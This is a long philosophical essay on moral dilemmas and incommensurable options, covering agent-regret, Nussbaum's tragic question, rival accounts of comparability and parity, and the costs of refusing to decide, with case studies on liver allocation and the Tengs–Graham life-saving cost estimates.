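The encyclopedia describes a driver, Bill, who is within the speed limit and has the right of way when seven-year-old Johnny sleds under his car and dies. Bill isn't at fault, yet most people would find him oddly cold if he said that he regretted the death but had nothing to feel guilty about. Williams later called what Bill feels agent-regret. Sussman (2014) explains that only the person who did the act can properly feel it, but that it involves no presumption of fault.

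Agent-regret poses a problem for Williams's earlier argument. If Bill can properly feel something close to guilt without having done wrong, then perhaps the student can too. The cases differ because Bill killed Johnny by accident, while the student would leave his mother deliberately. Still, Bill's case shows that a feeling can be both fitting and personal without being evidence of a wrong.

Philippa Foot replied to Williams by separating two uses of "ought". People sometimes use it to report an obligation, such as keeping a promise, and sometimes to say what someone should do all things considered. The student may have obligations to both his mother and his country, and whichever he breaks may call for an apology. It does not follow that, all things considered, he ought to stay and also ought to go.

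Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Promises suggest what that step might be. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person he promised. If he had merely planned to spend the afternoon reading, he would owe nobody anything. The difference seems to be that the promise gave another person a claim on him, and a good reason for breaking it does not cancel that claim.

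However, making amends does not always show that a claim went unmet. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda, and who then encourages Belinda and gives her tips for improving. Belinda had no right to the place, so the coach is just being decent.

How much these replies weaken the argument depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which a person does something wrong whatever she does, where "wrong" means that blame or guilt would be appropriate. He adds that the less "wrong" implies, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. It is hard to believe that Sophie deserves blame whichever child she names, but much easier to believe that she fails to give one child something that the child had every claim to. The argument from remainder supports this weaker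 conclusion fairly well and the stronger one hardly at all. Even the weaker conclusion makes it risky for an adviser to say "you have nothing to answer for".

Sophie's case raises another problem for opponents of dilemmas. They usually say that one obligation overrides the other, but in a symmetrical dilemma both come from the same rule, and a rule can't override itself. Zimmerman and others answer that Sophie has only one duty, which is to save one child or the other. Most people think the same way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. Some philosophers find this answer less convincing when every option seems forbidden. The rescuer only fails to save the second swimmer, while Sophie has to pick a child for the guards to kill.

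### Nussbaum's two questions

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, applies the idea of a moral remainder to public policy. She writes that in every choice people face "the obvious question" of what to do. In some choices they also face, or should face, "the tragic question" of whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. A person may see clearly which option to choose and still see that choosing it is terrible.

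Her reading of Agamemnon in *Aeschylus and Practical Conflict* illustrates this. She notes that he speaks of killing his daughter in the future indicative ("if I shall rend my own child") but of abandoning the expedition only in a weak deliberative form ("How should I become a deserter?"). She takes the grammar to show that he regards the sacrifice as the better choice. But he also asks which of his options is "without evils", and he knows that neither is.

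Nussbaum thinks such conflicts happen to ordinary people as well as kings. In *Martha Nussbaum*, an interview with Bill Moyers, she describes people who have both a career and children, herself included. She says that however well they organise their lives, events they can't prevent will eventually make them neglect one or the other.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses of each option and recommends the one with the highest total. Nussbaum accepts that this helps with the obvious question. Her complaint is that it can neither pose nor answer the tragic one, and often hides it by suggesting that the obvious question is the only one worth asking. A little algebra shows how a wrong can disappear. Suppose that options A and B have benefits a and b, and that each involves a wrong whose cost an analyst puts at W. The difference between them is:

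(a − W) − (b − W) = a − b

The wrong, W, counts equally against both options, so however serious it is, it doesn't affect which one is better. An analyst who only wants to know which option is better can leave it out.

A defender of the method could reply that W matters again once the list of options is longer. If the government could have spent c in advance to get the benefit a without wronging anyone, doing so would have been worthwhile whenever c was less than W. This is a fair reply, but someone still has to think of prevention and add it to the list, which Nussbaum hopes the tragic question will prompt. The analyst also has to put a figure on W, and some philosophers deny that this is always possible. Lisa Tessman calls a moral requirement non-negotiable if no benefit can counterbalance its violation. Nussbaum applies her argument to the basic entitlements that a constitution might guarantee,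 which people often think of in a similar way.

She claims that facing the tragic question helps people design a society in which such choices arise less often. Marcus had already argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions to reduce conflicts between duties. For example, a working parent whose department meets at five o'clock has to decide every week whether to miss the meeting or collect her child late. Even if she answered the obvious question correctly each time, the problem would continue. A head of department who noticed that both options were bad might move the meeting to the morning.

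The claim is plausible, and Nussbaum supports it with an argument and with cases from literature, philosophy and contemporary life. The cases can show that asking the tragic question could lead to reform, but not that it usually does. The head of department might have moved the meeting simply because staff complained. Better evidence would come from checking whether hospitals or councils that record whom their decisions wronged go on to change more than similar ones that record only what they decided. Calling a choice tragic could even hinder reform, if officials come to see the choice as nobody's fault and stop looking for a remedy.

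Nussbaum rejects another way to avoid tragic choices, which is to care about fewer things. On her view, the parent should not have to solve her problem by caring less about her child. In remarks quoted in The Marginalian's *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on How to Live with Our Human Fragility* (2014), she says people should live with deep commitments and not limit their desires to fit the way the world goes, even though this sometimes leads to tragedy.

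### Tragedy without incommensurability

It is tempting to think that tragic choices are tragic because nobody can rank the options. Thomas Nagel's argument for dilemmas encourages the thought. As *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* reports it, he held that values such as utility and justice do not reduce to one another and cannot always be compared, so some conflicts between them may have no resolution. That is one way for a dilemma to arise, but a choice can be tragic without it. Examples from this and earlier sections fill every combination:

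| How the options compare | Not tragic | Tragic |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | A family that needs a boiler more than a holiday | Agamemnon, on Nussbaum's reading |
| They are equal | Two ten-pound notes | Sophie, if her options are equally bad |
| They are incommensurable | The lawyer and the clarinettist | Sartre's student, if he knew how each course would turn out and still could not rank them |

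Even if one child's slightly better chance of survival settled what Sophie should do, her choice would be just as tragic.

James Griffin explains why people confuse tragedy with incommensurability. In many dilemmas, nothing a person gains can replace what she gives up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with ice cream. Someone who gives up one scoop of vanilla to get two has no reason to feel a loss. If she gives up a scoop of chocolate for two of vanilla, she may miss the chocolate, even though she clearly prefers vanilla. Similarly, victory at Troy would not replace Agamemnon's daughter, whether or not the expedition mattered more.

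Thomas Hurka argued in 1996 that regret can be rational even after someone has chosen the better option. If he is right, people cannot conclude that two options were incommensurable just because they would have regretted choosing either one. A woman who turned down a job abroad to look after her father may regret losing the job because it was worth having, even if staying was clearly better.

Polidori (2023), in *Tragedy as an Independent Real-World Phenomenon*, separates tragedy from conflict. He defines tragedy as what happens when the world obstructs something that truly matters, so a writer who loses years of work on a novel in a house fire suffers a tragedy without having to choose anything. This definition covers much more than tragic choices, but it supports the same point, because the writer's loss does not depend on comparing the novel with something else.

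Being honest about a tragic choice therefore means naming the loss, and an adviser can do that while giving a verdict. In Boot's example of the expensive treatment, a hospital that treats only the patients with the serious form of the disease could tell the others, "We think this was the right decision. You also had a good claim to the treatment, and we did not meet it." If it said only that the two groups' claims were incommensurable, that might well be true, but the untreated patients would still not know whether the hospital thought it owed them anything.

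## The reply that the options can be compared after all

The argument that a ranking would be false starts from the claim that some options are incommensurable, and the usual evidence for that claim is the small improvement test. Neither the legal career L nor the musical career C seems better, and L+, the same legal career with a slightly higher salary, does not seem better than C either. Many philosophers agree that people react this way but reject the conclusion that the careers are incommensurable.

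Philosophers who think the careers can be compared have four main explanations for why neither seems better and the two don't seem equal. One career may be better, or the two may be equal, without anybody knowing it. The meaning of words like "better" may guarantee that one career is better or the two are equal. It may be vague which career is better. Or the careers may be on a par, the fourth relation that Chang proposes. Of these four explanations, only parity makes it true to call the careers incommensurable, and even then the statement can mislead.

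### A ranking that nobody can find

Donald Regan argued in 1997 that in supposed cases of incommensurability one option is at least as good as the other, although, in Chang's summary, it is sometimes hard to know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Forrester (2022) with a similar suggestion. With more knowledge people might be able to rank the options and even say how far apart they are, but that knowledge may be difficult or impossible to get. This is a form of epistemicism, the idea that an apparent gap in the facts is a gap in what people know.

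Ignorance can explain the result of the small improvement test, as an invented example shows. Suppose that C is worth 73 points on the true scale, L is worth 70 and L with the higher salary (L+) is worth 70.5. Suppose also that people comparing very different careers can detect only differences of five points or more. C is three points better than L and 2.5 points better than L+, so people can't tell which career is better in either pair. But they can see that L+ is better than L, because those careers differ only in pay. This is the pattern that the test finds, even though C is better than both L and L+.

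Epistemicism also makes sense of why people lie awake over such choices, talk to friends and try to imagine each life in detail, as if there were something to find out. Regan appealed to the requirements of practical reason. One way to develop his argument is to say that a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the others. If law and music were incommensurable, nobody could justify choosing either, which seems too pessimistic. But the premise is open to doubt. Sen defended a rival theory, on which a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, and both careers meet that standard even if they are incommensurable.

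Epistemicists have more trouble explaining what people are ignorant of. Someone could know every relevant fact about the two careers, including the hours, the colleagues and how much she would enjoy each one, and still be unable to rank them. Parfit thought that in some comparisons the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". An epistemicist can reply that she still doesn't know how much each fact matters. This reply is coherent, but it commits him to a correct weighting that perhaps no one could know, and he needs to explain what makes it correct. People often can't rank options because they lack relevant facts, and Sartre's student lacked many. But if no further fact would help, it is hard to say how an unknown ranking differs from no ranking at all.

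### Comparatives without gaps

A different argument starts from grammar. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend a principle about every comparative expression in ordinary language, whether it concerns value or not. They call it Comparability. For any adjective F:

provided that x and y are each at least as F as themselves, one of the two is at least as F as the other.

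The condition at the start excludes things to which the adjective doesn't apply. The number five isn't as blue as itself, so the principle doesn't imply that the number and the sky can be compared in blueness. But any career is as good as itself. If the principle is correct, L is at least as good as C or C is at least as good as L, and the two cannot be incommensurable.

Dorr and colleagues' first argument comes from inferences that people make without thinking. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's. The inference seems just as safe with "funny" or "beautiful", although these words cover many different qualities. If two papers could be incommensurable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. People don't reason this way about all relations. Nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part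 of the carburettor. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that when two things are compared, either one ranks higher or they are equal, whereas two things can be unrelated by parthood.

A believer in incommensurability can say that the inference has rare exceptions that speakers overlook. The second argument is harder to dismiss because it starts from a principle that seems unrelated to incommensurability. Under this principle, which Dorr and colleagues call Strong Monotonicity, if x is F and y is not, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. It implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Now suppose that L+ is a good career, that L just misses being good, and that C is incommensurable with both.

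1. Either C is a good career or it is not.
2. If C is good, it is better than L, which is not.
3. If C is not good, L+ is better than C.
4. Either way, C is not incommensurable with both L and L+.

So if C is incommensurable with both, then L and L+ must be both good or both not good. But the same reasoning applies to any two careers that differ by a few dollars, as long as some third career is incommensurable with both. Someone who believes in incommensurability has every reason to think such a third career always exists. A salary of $60,000 is 4,000 ten-dollar steps away from one of $20,000, and no step can take us from a good career to one that isn't good. So either all careers are good or none are, which is absurd.

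One way to defend incommensurability is to say that the line between good and other careers is special, so that no career is incommensurable with careers on both sides of it. Dorr and colleagues reply that "very good" and "extremely good" would each need such a line too, which would confine incommensurability to ever narrower bands. The other way is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Johan Gustafsson has done so for "good", and *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers the arguments that rely on it. A good career is obviously better than a bad one, but it is less obvious that a barely good career in music is better than a career in law that only just fails to be good. Still, most people would accept the general claim that any good career is better than any career that isn't, and someone who rejects it has to explain why it sounds so plausible.

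The argument from language also has drawbacks. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and they grant that opponents may see these as more reasons to reject it.

Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", an adviser's difficulty remains. In the example of the school places, one policy counted as better only if it won on every permissible weighting, and neither did. Dorr and colleagues would deny that this is what "better" means. They point out that "at least as interested in every subject as" looks like a comparative but is a statement about many separate comparisons, so it may hold in neither direction. The same is true of "wins on every permissible weighting". They also reject Rabinowicz's account of betterness as what reason requires people to prefer. They argue that, on his account, A could be at least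 as good as B, and B not at least as good as A, without A being better. If they are right, the town would be wrong to say that the policies are unequal and neither is better. But it could still say that neither wins on every weighting that reason allows, which is what made the decision hard.

### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

John Broome proposed in 1997 that apparent incommensurability is only vagueness in the word "better". "Bald" is vague in the same way. Counting a borderline man's hairs would not settle whether he is bald, because the word has no exact threshold. Broome still defends the view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), though with different arguments.

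He relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word can be made exact in many ways that fit how people use it, and each of these is called a sharpening. One sharpening of "bald" might set the limit at 10,000 hairs and another at 10,001. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and definitely false if it is false on every one.

In the school example, each weight on liberty from 0.4 to 0.6 can be treated as a sharpening of "better". The lottery, B, is better at 0.4 and parental choice, A, is better at 0.6, so "A is better" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. The same goes for "B is better" and for "they are equally good", which is true only at 0.5. But at every weight one of these three statements is true. The declaration that neither policy is better and they are not equal is therefore false at every weight, and so definitely false,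 even though nobody can say which part of it is wrong. Supervaluation has this odd result for vague words generally. For example, it implies that a borderline man is definitely either bald or not bald, although he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald.

Broome uses "incommensurate" more broadly than Raz does. He calls two options incommensurate when neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equal, so he accepts that Sartre's student faces incommensurate options. When this is only vagueness, he calls it soft incommensurateness. Raz had in mind hard incommensurateness, where the options are definitely not ranked and definitely not equal, and Broome thinks that betterness is never incommensurate in this way.

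In 1997 his main argument used what he called the collapsing principle. It applies to any comparative, such as "redder" or "better":

If X is definitely not F-er than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not F-er than X, then Y is definitely F-er than X.

The idea behind the principle is that Y has at least a borderline claim to be F-er, while X has no claim at all, and this difference seems enough to put Y ahead. Comparing C with a long row of legal careers, each slightly better than the one before, shows how the principle excludes hard incommensurateness.

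1. Suppose that some careers in the middle of the row are incommensurable with C in the hard sense.
2. The best careers in the row are definitely better than C. Because "better" is vague, there is no sharp line between them and the middle, so some careers in between are borderline. Call one of them L*.
3. C is definitely not better than L*, because L* is better than the careers in the middle, and C is definitely not better than those.
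4. Because L* is borderline, it is not definite that L* is not better than C.
5. By the collapsing principle, L* is definitely better than C.
6. But then L* is not borderline, which contradicts step 2.

Everybody accepts that "better" is vague. If the collapsing principle is true, then, we have to give up step 1.

Erik Carlson called the collapsing principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Luke Elson offered a counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that Broome now accepts. In Broome's retelling, Elson thinks any large country is a better holiday destination than any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, since it is at best equal. But it is not definite that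 France is not better than Ireland, because France may count as large. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is true only if France is definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result.

Broome replies that Elson's preference is contrived and that the principle may hold in common cases. He says he knows of no more natural property that behaves like this. But Dorr and colleagues, who share his suspicion of incommensurability, give an example using weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier than the original bronze and definitely lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. Only part of the crown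 would then belong to the statue, which nobody believes. In both examples, the borderline item would be exactly equal to one of its neighbours on any sharpening. Careers are not usually like that, so the examples refute the principle as a general truth without showing that it fails for careers.

Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker version. Under the same conditions, Y is definitely either F-er than X or equally F. This avoids Elson's counterexample, since France is definitely at least as good as Ireland, but it still excludes hard incommensurateness. If L* and M are both borderline careers in the row, and M is slightly worse, the weaker principle implies that M is definitely at least as good as C. L* is definitely better than M, so it is definitely better than C, which contradicts the assumption that it is borderline. However, Broome himself sees no independent reason to accept the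 weaker version. Someone who believes in incommensurable careers has further reason to doubt it, because she would have to agree that a career that is only a borderline case of being better than C is definitely no worse than C and definitely comparable with it.

The vagueness account can do without either version. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues without the collapsing principle that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if vagueness already explains the cases, there is no need to believe in anything more mysterious. Broome now relies mainly on the fact that vagueness comes in degrees, and on what this implies for people who make several such choices in a row. In the school example, A beats B on half of the range of weights, while the improved policy A+ beats it on five-eighths. If the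 weights are sharpenings, A+ is closer than A to being definitely better than B, which matches the feeling that improving an option brings it nearer to winning. But if A and A+ are both incommensurable with B in the hard sense, they stand in the same relation to it. Broome does not treat this as conclusive, because he admits that a defender of hard incommensurateness might find some other basis for the degrees.

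### Parity and the chain of sculptors

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. Henrik Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability*, divides her argument for parity into three parts. She argues first that neither artist is more creative and that they are not equally creative, then that they are still comparable, and finally that vagueness does not explain the case.

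Chang first uses the small improvement test to argue that Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally creative, since a slightly more creative Mozart would not thereby be more creative than Michelangelo. Raz would conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang disagrees, based on what is known as the chaining argument.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, using a sequence of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo. Each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before, in one respect only, and the last is so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative. Mozart and the last sculptor are therefore comparable. The second-to-last sculptor is only slightly better in one respect, and Chang thinks that when two things are very different, such a small change cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is comparable with this sculptor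 too, and with each earlier one, back to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

Chang's argument looks like a sorites, the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if that were always true, a single grain would be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase is not vague. Elson thinks her defence fails and addresses only one of the two ways in which vagueness could undermine her argument. He also poses a dilemma. If "comparable" is vague, the apparent harmlessness of each small step is no better evidence than it is with heaps.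 If it is precise, a believer in incomparability can say that comparability ends at an exact point in the sequence.

The school example shows what such a point might look like. Suppose that policy A scored only 6.6 for liberty and still scored 3 for equality. B would then be better, because A would score lower at every permissible weight, even at a liberty weight of 0.6, where the totals are 5.16 and 5.2. If A's liberty score rose to 6.7, A would win by 5.22 to 5.2 at a weight of 0.6 but still lose at 0.4, so neither policy would be better overall. Improving A by a tenth of a point in one respect would therefore remove the ranking. Chang would say that the policies are still comparable, because they are now on a par. Raz would say that they have become incomparable. The scores fit both descriptions, so they give no reason to accept Chang's assumption about small changes to anyone who doubts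 it.

Rabinowicz explains parity differently, counting two things as on a par when reason permits people to prefer either one. This account does not depend on the sequence of sculptors, and it fits the school policies well if all the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible. But his method produces 15 logically possible value relations, many more than the usual three plus parity, though he grants that other considerations may limit how many can occur.

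In the third part of her case, Chang argues that hard comparisons feel different from vague ones. If a man is borderline bald, people may settle the question by deciding to call him bald. With two careers, she says, a further question remains after someone has listed the acceptable answers, and people who answer it differently really disagree. Dorr and colleagues reply with a row of careers that alternates between law and music and slowly gets better, in which no career seems better or worse than the next. At each point in the row, people will be inclined to deny that one career is good while its neighbour is not. Together, these denials imply that the best career in the row is good only if the worst one is. This is a typical puzzle about vagueness, yet it feels no different from the difficulty of ranking neighbouring careers, and people can disagree just as seriously about which careers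 are good. The reply shows that people can't tell by introspection whether they are facing vagueness or parity, though it doesn't prove that hard cases are vague.

Chang holds that a choice can be rational only if the options stand in some positive relation to each other. If parity exists, it provides such a relation when neither option is better and the two are not equal, and a person could then settle the matter by committing herself to one of them. In her 1997 thesis, Chang went further and argued that no bearers of value are ever incomparable. On that view, anyone who tells Sartre's student that his options cannot be compared is mistaken, however hard he finds the choice.

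### What the small improvement test leaves open

The test relies on people's reactions: they rank L+ above L but can't rank either against C. Each of the rival accounts predicts these reactions. In the example with points out of a hundred, the reactions came from ignorance, and the premise that neither original career is better was false. If "better" is vague, no premise is definitely false, but at least one is false on any way of making "better" precise, so they can't all be true together. If the careers are on a par, all the premises are true, and only the conclusion that the careers are incomparable is false.

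The school policies illustrate the same point with a single set of scores. An epistemicist will treat the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 as guesses about one correct weight that nobody knows. Broome could treat them as different ways of making "better" precise, and Chang, Raz and Rabinowicz could treat them as different weightings that reason permits. Whichever interpretation is right, A+ beats A at every weight but beats B at only some. Making the improvement smaller or repeating the test with other policies will not settle which one is right, because the dispute is about what the weights represent.

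The test may also rule out equality in ordinary cases where most people would accept it. Dorr and colleagues imagine the chair of a hiring committee who says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant could object that if one of them had taught one more class, her CV would have been slightly better than it is, but surely not better than the other candidate's, so the two can't have been equal. Most people would find this objection silly. One explanation is that "equally good" has a looser and a stricter sense. In the looser sense, the CVs are equal and one class makes no difference. Once somebody draws attention to the class, people switch to the stricter sense. The same shift could be happening with the careers, in which case there may be no single sense of "better" in which every premise of the test is true.

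Many philosophers who defend incommensurability state it cautiously. Dorr and colleagues, who take this caution as evidence of vagueness, collect examples such as Parfit's remark that we "might claim" that neither of two things is better, and Chang's supposition that we "rationally judge" it. Whether or not they are right about vagueness, an adviser who tells a client flatly that neither option is better and that the two are not equal goes further than some of the philosophers who developed the arguments for that view.

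She may be right, but her statement contradicts the epistemicist, Dorr and colleagues, and Broome, and the client's inability to rank the options is no evidence against any of them. If that inability is her only evidence, she is claiming more than it supports, as she would be if she told him that a hidden ranking must exist. What she can honestly say depends on which of these accounts she accepts.

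The table's verdict on vagueness assumes supervaluation. Some theories of vagueness reject the rule that either a statement or its denial must be true, and under those theories the declaration may be neither true nor false.

| Account | Is "they are incommensurable" true? | What an honest speaker who accepts the account should say |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking exists but is unknown | False | "One is better or they are equal, but I don't know which." |
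| Comparatives leave no gaps | False, if "good" applies to both options | "One is at least as good as the other, but I can't say which." |
| It is vague which ranking holds | False on supervaluation; neither on some other theories | "Neither is definitely better, and they aren't definitely equal." |
| The options are on a par | True, but misleading if the listener takes it to mean "incomparable" | "Neither is better and they aren't equal, but they can be compared. They are on a par." |

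## The argument that refusing to resolve is itself a costly decision

An adviser may be entirely honest when she tells Sartre's student that neither course is definitely better, or that one is better but she can't say which. But the student is still at home with his mother. If he spends the winter deciding whether to stay with her or join the Free French, he will have spent it looking after her, and so will have taken one of his two options without anyone having given a reason for it.

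The argument against refusing to choose starts from cases like this:

1. If nobody chooses by a certain time, either a default outcome follows or the choice passes to somebody else.
2. A person who could choose before then, and who knows this, could bring about a different result.
3. So if she refuses to choose, she lets that result stand when she could have changed it.
4. Letting it stand can affect people as much as choosing would, so it needs a justification too.
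5. "These options can't be ranked" does not justify it, because that is no more a reason for the default than for the alternative.

Step 4 is the most disputed. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a doctor may not kill one patient to save two others. If they are right, refusing to act is sometimes justified even when it allows great harm. But the refusal is then justified because killing is wrong, and a doctor who could rank the outcomes would have the same reason to refuse.

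The argument applies to people who decline to act, but declaring options incommensurable need not lead to inaction. An adviser can say, "Neither course is better and they aren't equal, but the boat leaves on Thursday, so decide by Wednesday." The argument counts against her only if she stops at the declaration and doesn't press for a decision.

Sophie's case shows how bad a default can be. Because the guard will have both children killed if she names neither, her inability to rank them is no reason to refuse. She might have a different reason, such as a conviction that she must not take part in a murder. Some people would respect that, but a child she could have saved would die. The guard decided what would happen if she stayed silent. If he had promised to release both children unless she spoke, she should have said nothing.

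### Where the liver goes

Sophie knows what will happen if she refuses to choose, but in public policy the default is often an old rule that people have stopped noticing. The allocation of livers for transplant in the United States is an example. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, explains that when an organ from a dead donor becomes available, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranks the candidates by fixed rules, and the organ goes to the first who accepts it. A donated liver deteriorates within hours, so it must be allocated by some rule or wasted.

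It is hard to decide how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers widely means the sickest patients can get one wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) asks how many deaths geographic equity is worth and treats the question as a real case of incommensurability.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated the consequences of different answers. They used records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011, and averaged 20 runs for each version of a rule. The rules belonged to seven families. Some drew circles around the donor's hospital, and others divided the country into districts. One family ranked most adult candidates by a single formula:

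score = urgency − λ × distance

Urgency can be the patient's MELD score, a standard measure of how severe liver disease is, and λ is the penalty for each mile between the patient and the donor's hospital. Suppose Ana has a score of 35 and is 500 miles away, while Ben has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away.

| Penalty per mile (λ) | Ana's score | Ben's score | Who gets the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
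| 0 | 35 | 28 | Ana |
| 0.01 | 30 | 27.5 | Ana |
| 0.02 | 25 | 27 | Ben |

The order changes when λ is about 0.0156. A policymaker who leaves distance out of the formula, thinking that nobody can weigh it against urgency, sets λ at zero and sends the liver to Ana. Bertsimas and colleagues also simulated this rule, as "national sharing".

According to Wang, the researchers simulated hundreds of versions of the organ allocation rules and recorded the total deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distances that organs travelled. They then plotted the Pareto frontier of these rules. Transplant policymakers can reject any rule that isn't on the frontier without weighing these measures against each other, because some other rule is better in at least one respect and no worse in the rest. The simulations do not settle which rule on the frontier to adopt, and the researchers left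 that choice to the policymakers.

It was reasonable for them to stop there, since they had no authority to decide whose lives to put at risk. But policymakers can't, because the next liver has to go to someone. McDermott and Balfour (2024) report in *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024* that the network's liver committee started work in December 2021 on replacing its system of priority classes with a points formula. In July 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), told it to pause. The committee's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025) describes this as a pause rather than a cancellation and notes that members worried about losing momentum.

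The existing rule for allocating livers stayed in force during the pause. It puts patients into classes by urgency and distance, so it makes its own trade-off between the two. The committee meanwhile turned to changes that didn't depend on the new formula. One would give more priority to patients who need several organs at once, which is also a decision about who should wait longer.

Whether such a pause does harm overall depends on how the old rule compares with its replacement. If another rule would save more lives and be no worse in any other respect, every month of delay does avoidable harm. If both rules are on the frontier and incommensurable, the delay helps some patients and hurts others but is not worse overall. The patients it hurts could still ask why the old rule should be the one kept.

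Lung allocation provides some evidence of the harm delay can do. The network adopted a points formula for lungs in March 2023. Papalexopoulos and colleagues, who helped design it, projected that it would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, and an independent simulation put the number at 87. Both figures are only simulated, but if they are right, each extra year under the old rule led to between 62 and 87 more deaths. Papalexopoulos and colleagues also report that developing a new rule for kidneys took a decade, during which the network simulated well over 30 options.

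Adopting a rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that a rise in organs going to patients out of the official order correlates with the introduction of the new lung formula, though this doesn't show that the formula caused it. According to ConsultantLive, a medical news site, 19% of all organ allocations in 2024 departed from the official order. In those cases, someone other than the policymakers decided who would be passed over.

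### Trade-offs that nobody announces

The formula for allocating donor livers is at least public, so anyone can see how it weighs urgency and distance. Governments also make trade-offs when they fund one programme and not another, often without comparing the two. *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), by the American researchers Tammy Tengs and John Graham, is the best-known attempt to measure what is lost as a result.

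*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tengs, Graham and others, collected published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccination to pollution control. The median measure cost $42,000 for each year of life it saved. Tengs later described a follow-up study in a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. She and Graham took the 185 measures with national figures and asked experts how widely each was used. They estimated that these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would save about 1.23 million years of life, roughly twice as many, and an additional 60,200 lives a year.

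In an example from Tengs, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. About a fifth of black newborns were not being screened. Covering them would have cost $45,000 and saved 192 years of life. The same amount spent at the phosphorus plants saved about three days of life. The country was spending its money as if a year of life near a phosphorus plant were worth more than 20,000 times as much as a year of a newborn's life, though probably no official ever decided that it was.

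The total of 60,200 lives is much less secure than the example. Heinzerling (2002) re-examined the study in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. She is a law professor who had opposed Graham's nomination to run the White House office that reviews regulations, so she was not a neutral critic, but her objections are specific. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of them. Tengs had said that the study treated just 20 of all 185 measures as completely unused. It must therefore have counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly in force although no agency had required them, which would mean that Tengs and Graham were reallocating money that nobody was spending.

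Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted, some of these measures might be partly in use anyway. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would voluntarily pay for such expensive controls. She also found that the list repeated some measures and included the phosphorus plants five times. She could not calculate a corrected total because the published study did not identify the measures it had counted as in use.

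She also objected to how politicians and Graham himself had used the figure. Graham had called the loss "statistical murder" and used it to argue for reforming federal regulation. But more than half of the possible gain came from medicine, and less than 2% came from moving money within the EPA's own programmes. Tengs agreed that the papers were not about the EPA. In her report for the think tank, however, she applied the method to 139 government regulations and concluded that the same $4.11 billion could save 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. This calculation is open to the same doubt about which measures were really in force.

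So the study does not give a reliable number of deaths, although it makes a good case that spending on safety was inconsistent. Its relevance to incommensurability is also limited, because it compared years of life with years of life. The examples of the newborns and the phosphorus plants show what can happen when people fail to compare things they could have compared. Someone who believes that many moral options are incommensurable can accept this and still recommend the screening.

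Heinzerling's remaining objections involve harder comparisons. Counting years of life favours the young over the old. Tengs and Graham also reduced future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted for about an eighth of a year today. They left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems. Each of these was a choice of weighting, and a reasonable person could have chosen differently. Different weightings would have changed the total, which is a good reason to print them next to it.

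### Choosing whether to compare

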